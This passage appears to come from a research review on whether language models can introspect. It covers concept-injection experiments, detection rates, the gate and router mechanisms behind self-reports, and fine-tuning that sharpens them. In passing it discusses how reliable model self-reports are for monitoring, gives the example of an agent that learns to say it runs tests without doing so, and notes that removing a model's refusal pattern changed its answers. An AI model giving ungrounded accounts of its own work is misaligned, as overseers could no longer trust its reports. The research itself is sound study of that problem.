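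He measures how often a model's report ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. Across 11,216 matched pairs of runs from the two models he tested most heavily, the score was about 0.5007. He calculates that any advantage over guessing is below 0.0015, which is too small to be useful for monitoring a model.

Ferrara also found that the activations of these two models contained information about the alteration that their answers didn't reflect. He trained a simple classifier on the activations at the layer he had altered, and it could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. When it read later layers, closer to the output, it made no errors on 48 test cases.

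This is strong evidence about the question as asked, but the tiny margin of error makes it look more general than it is. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two heavily tested models, answered no every time, which gives a score of exactly 0.5 however many times the question is repeated. The model also had to state its confidence, which was lower in the altered runs by enough to score 0.647. This could be a faint sign that it registered the change, or just what happens to confidence when someone interferes with a network.

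Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in larger models. When Qwen and Llama answered "no" to detecting a thought that was present, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times more than in control trials. Later layers then suppressed this preference. Counting yes answers would record these trials as failures to detect the thought.

The result also depends on how one treats answers that don't follow the required format. Ferrara dropped them. Counting them as reports of no change would have shifted his estimate by 32 times its own size, but not in the models' favor. His conclusion that the models can't usefully report these changes still holds, but the precision of the estimate doesn't mean much.

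### Size, training or method

Other researchers have had more success with small models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled words. They either planted a concept at one of the words or planted none, then asked the model for the label of the altered word or "none". They read the answer from the model's probabilities for its first token, before it had written anything it could use as a clue. On average, Gemma 3 12B picked the right word 66.0% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 44.3%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words.

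Ferrara also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found nothing. Both studies used the instruction-following version, so neither size nor training can fully explain the difference. But Zou and colleagues made their task easier by choosing the layer and strength that worked best for each model and keeping only the 300 concepts it located most accurately. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama also wrongly picked out a word, instead of answering "none", in about 87% of the runs in which the researchers had planted nothing.

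Ferrara's alterations, unlike theirs, gave the model no concept to name. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concepts with random patterns of the same size, the models located them less often than chance. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even when the patterns were stronger than concepts needed to be. Perhaps models notice meaningful disturbances more easily than meaningless ones.

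However, models can also locate alterations that have no meaning. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine short sentences, altered its processing of one and asked which one they had altered. Half the alterations represented concepts and half were random patterns. OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from throughout its training, was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting. Even if it located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random patterns. Rubin and colleagues also cite Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that OLMo models learn in pretraining to locate two other meaningless disturbances: random noise in their activations and dropout, which switches some activations off.

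The method seems to matter most. Rubin and colleagues got their best result by planting a pattern at the first layer that was four times as strong as a typical activation. When they planted an equally strong pattern six layers later, the same model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. The form of the question probably matters too. When a model has to choose among nine sentences, even a slight leaning towards the right one will show in its answer, but a model that can answer "no" may do so despite a fairly strong leaning towards "yes".

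Training matters more for yes-or-no reports than for locating sentences, which the OLMo model did well without any training as a chatbot. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a pretrained OLMo model of about the same size made so many false claims that its yes-or-no reports were useless, and fine-tuning on good responses didn't help. The reports became informative only after training on pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. The pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject, and nobody had designed them to teach introspection.

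The effect of model size is still uncertain. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but among the others, more capable models didn't consistently do better. The simplest way to find out would be to ask a very large model Ferrara's questions, which no one has done.

Even success at locating a change may show little about whether a model can report its own computation. Rubin and colleagues trained a classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in OLMo's pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance. When the network's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. So the network's structure is enough for a disturbance in one sentence to leave a mark on later activations. A model that learns to read this mark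 has learned something about its own processing, but it may not be able to learn anything else that way, such as how it adds.

### How a model gets from a change to a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B comes to answer "yes" when asked whether a concept has been planted in it. The researchers used a trained approximation of parts of the network to identify *features*, patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input. They found that the model answers "no" by default. Certain features in its later layers, which they call gates, favour "no" and are most active when no concept has been planted. A planted concept excites many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and make "yes" possible.

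When the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their usual activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but gave the gates the activity they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The features that most directly favour "yes" did not matter. According to Anthropic, Claude's answers to factual questions work in a similar way. By default it says that it doesn't know, and recognising a famous name switches this default off.

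The researchers found that in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two patterns triggered detection in both directions. This counts against the idea that some concepts just happen to push the model towards "yes", because reversing a pattern that did so should make the model say "no". The model seems to respond to a departure from normal in either direction.

Different evidence carriers respond to different concepts. For granite, one carrier responds to geological terms. Hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small effect, converge on the same gates. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings well. By the time the evidence reaches the gates, most of the information about which concept it came from may no longer be needed, and naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

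Zou and colleagues object that the approximation used to find these features may not match what the network does. They looked at attention heads instead and found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a change. They also found one or two "router heads" in a later layer, depending on the model, that affect where it says the change is.

To separate the two roles, they combined the gate heads' output from a run with a concept planted at one word with the router heads' output from a run with a concept planted at another. The model usually named the word that matched the router heads. When they replaced the gate heads' output with that from a run with nothing planted, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. They could also change the answer by making the router heads attend to a different word.

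The two studies disagree about which components matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that no single attention head tested was important, and that removing whole layers of attention made little difference. But the studies used different tasks, and a model that has to report a location must carry information from that location to its answer. Both studies found one mechanism for detecting whether something has changed and another for identifying the details.

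This evidence does not settle whether models meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. Gemma's gates respond to many different planted concepts, which partly satisfies the broad sensitivity that Singh and colleagues asked for. But many of the gates are also active in and just before negative answers to ordinary questions, so they may have more to do with saying no than with the model's own states.

### What training adds

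A model that has information about its own computation might fail to report it only because of its training, since chatbots often learn to deny that they have thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised the model's detection rate nearly sixfold. False alarms also rose, though much less, so some of the increase came from a greater tendency to say yes to anything.

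The researchers then used examples of correct yes and no reports about 400 concepts to train a single list of numbers that is always added to Gemma's activations. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by about 75 percentage points, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by about 55, with no false alarms. Such a small addition could hardly contain a new detector. It also helped when the researchers planted concepts at layers after the one where they added it. They conclude that it mainly makes the model more assertive about what it could already detect.

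Fine-tuning can make models better at reporting changes to their computation. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had always given the same answer, on 400 random patterns. It then correctly classified all 200 test runs, 100 with new patterns and 100 in which he had changed nothing. A fairly small model can therefore learn to report such changes almost perfectly, at least at the layer used in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of planted concepts and name 71.2%, including concepts that weren't in the training data, with no false alarms. The training also made the models worse at refusing requests. Hahami and colleagues used what they call introspection fine-tuning to improve small models' ability to say which sentence had been altered.

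A reliabilist has no reason to discount a report because someone trained the model to make it. People who learn to recognise the early signs of a migraine can know that one is coming. The reliabilist asks whether the trained model responds to the state it reports. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that a model can report one of its internal signals accurately by relying on something that merely accompanies the signal. Models relied less on such substitutes after training on cases in which researchers had altered the signal.

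A planted pattern is also a very unusual thing for a model to report. Developers would rather know about computations that occur without interference, such as how an agent located a fault. Li and colleagues tried to get models to report such computations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Lederman and Mahowald cite this paper among the studies showing that models can learn to report internal states.

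Suppose developers wanted Claude to describe how it really adds. They could train it on the sentence "I estimate the sum and work out the last digit separately." Its report would be accurate but not grounded, like that of the agent that learns to say it runs the tests. To find out whether Claude had learned more than the sentence, researchers could disable the pathway that estimates the sum and ask again, because a grounded report would change. They would also have to make sure Claude couldn't infer the change from its own wrong answers, perhaps by asking before it gave any.

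### Which states can be put into words

Even with training, models may be able to report some internal states better than others. Zou and colleagues mention a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) of which internal representations a model can put into words. Results from concept injection suggest that the differences are large. Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts best when they were abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that in Gemma, the more strongly a concept's pattern favoured the word for that concept, the more it tended to resemble the patterns that the model detected easily, with a correlation of about 0.6.

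This may partly explain why Claude misdescribes its addition. The pattern for bread is linked to a word, but the pathway that estimates a sum presumably isn't. Even if the model could detect that pathway, it would have to connect it with a description it had rarely, if ever, read. Atkinson and colleagues' work on Macbeth's taste in condos suggests another obstacle, because a model could report a preference only if the network stored it early enough for the parts that produce words to use it.

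A model also has some control over what it represents. Lindsey asked models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations somewhat resembled the pattern for that word even when he told them not to think about it, but the resemblance was stronger when he told them to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The basic result held for every model he tested.

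This complicates the idea that a system could know its activations only by detecting or inferring them. Someone who decides to think about aquariums doesn't have to look inward to know what she is thinking about. A model that could do the same would have a kind of self-knowledge that concept injection can't reveal, since the researcher chooses the concept in those experiments. Lindsey's experiment can't reveal it either, because anyone could read the word in the instructions. In a better test, the model would choose a word from a list without writing it down, copy an unrelated sentence, and then name the word. Researchers could compare its answer with the activations recorded during the copying. If the two matched, they could repeat the test, inject a different word during the copying, and see whether the model named that word or its own choice.
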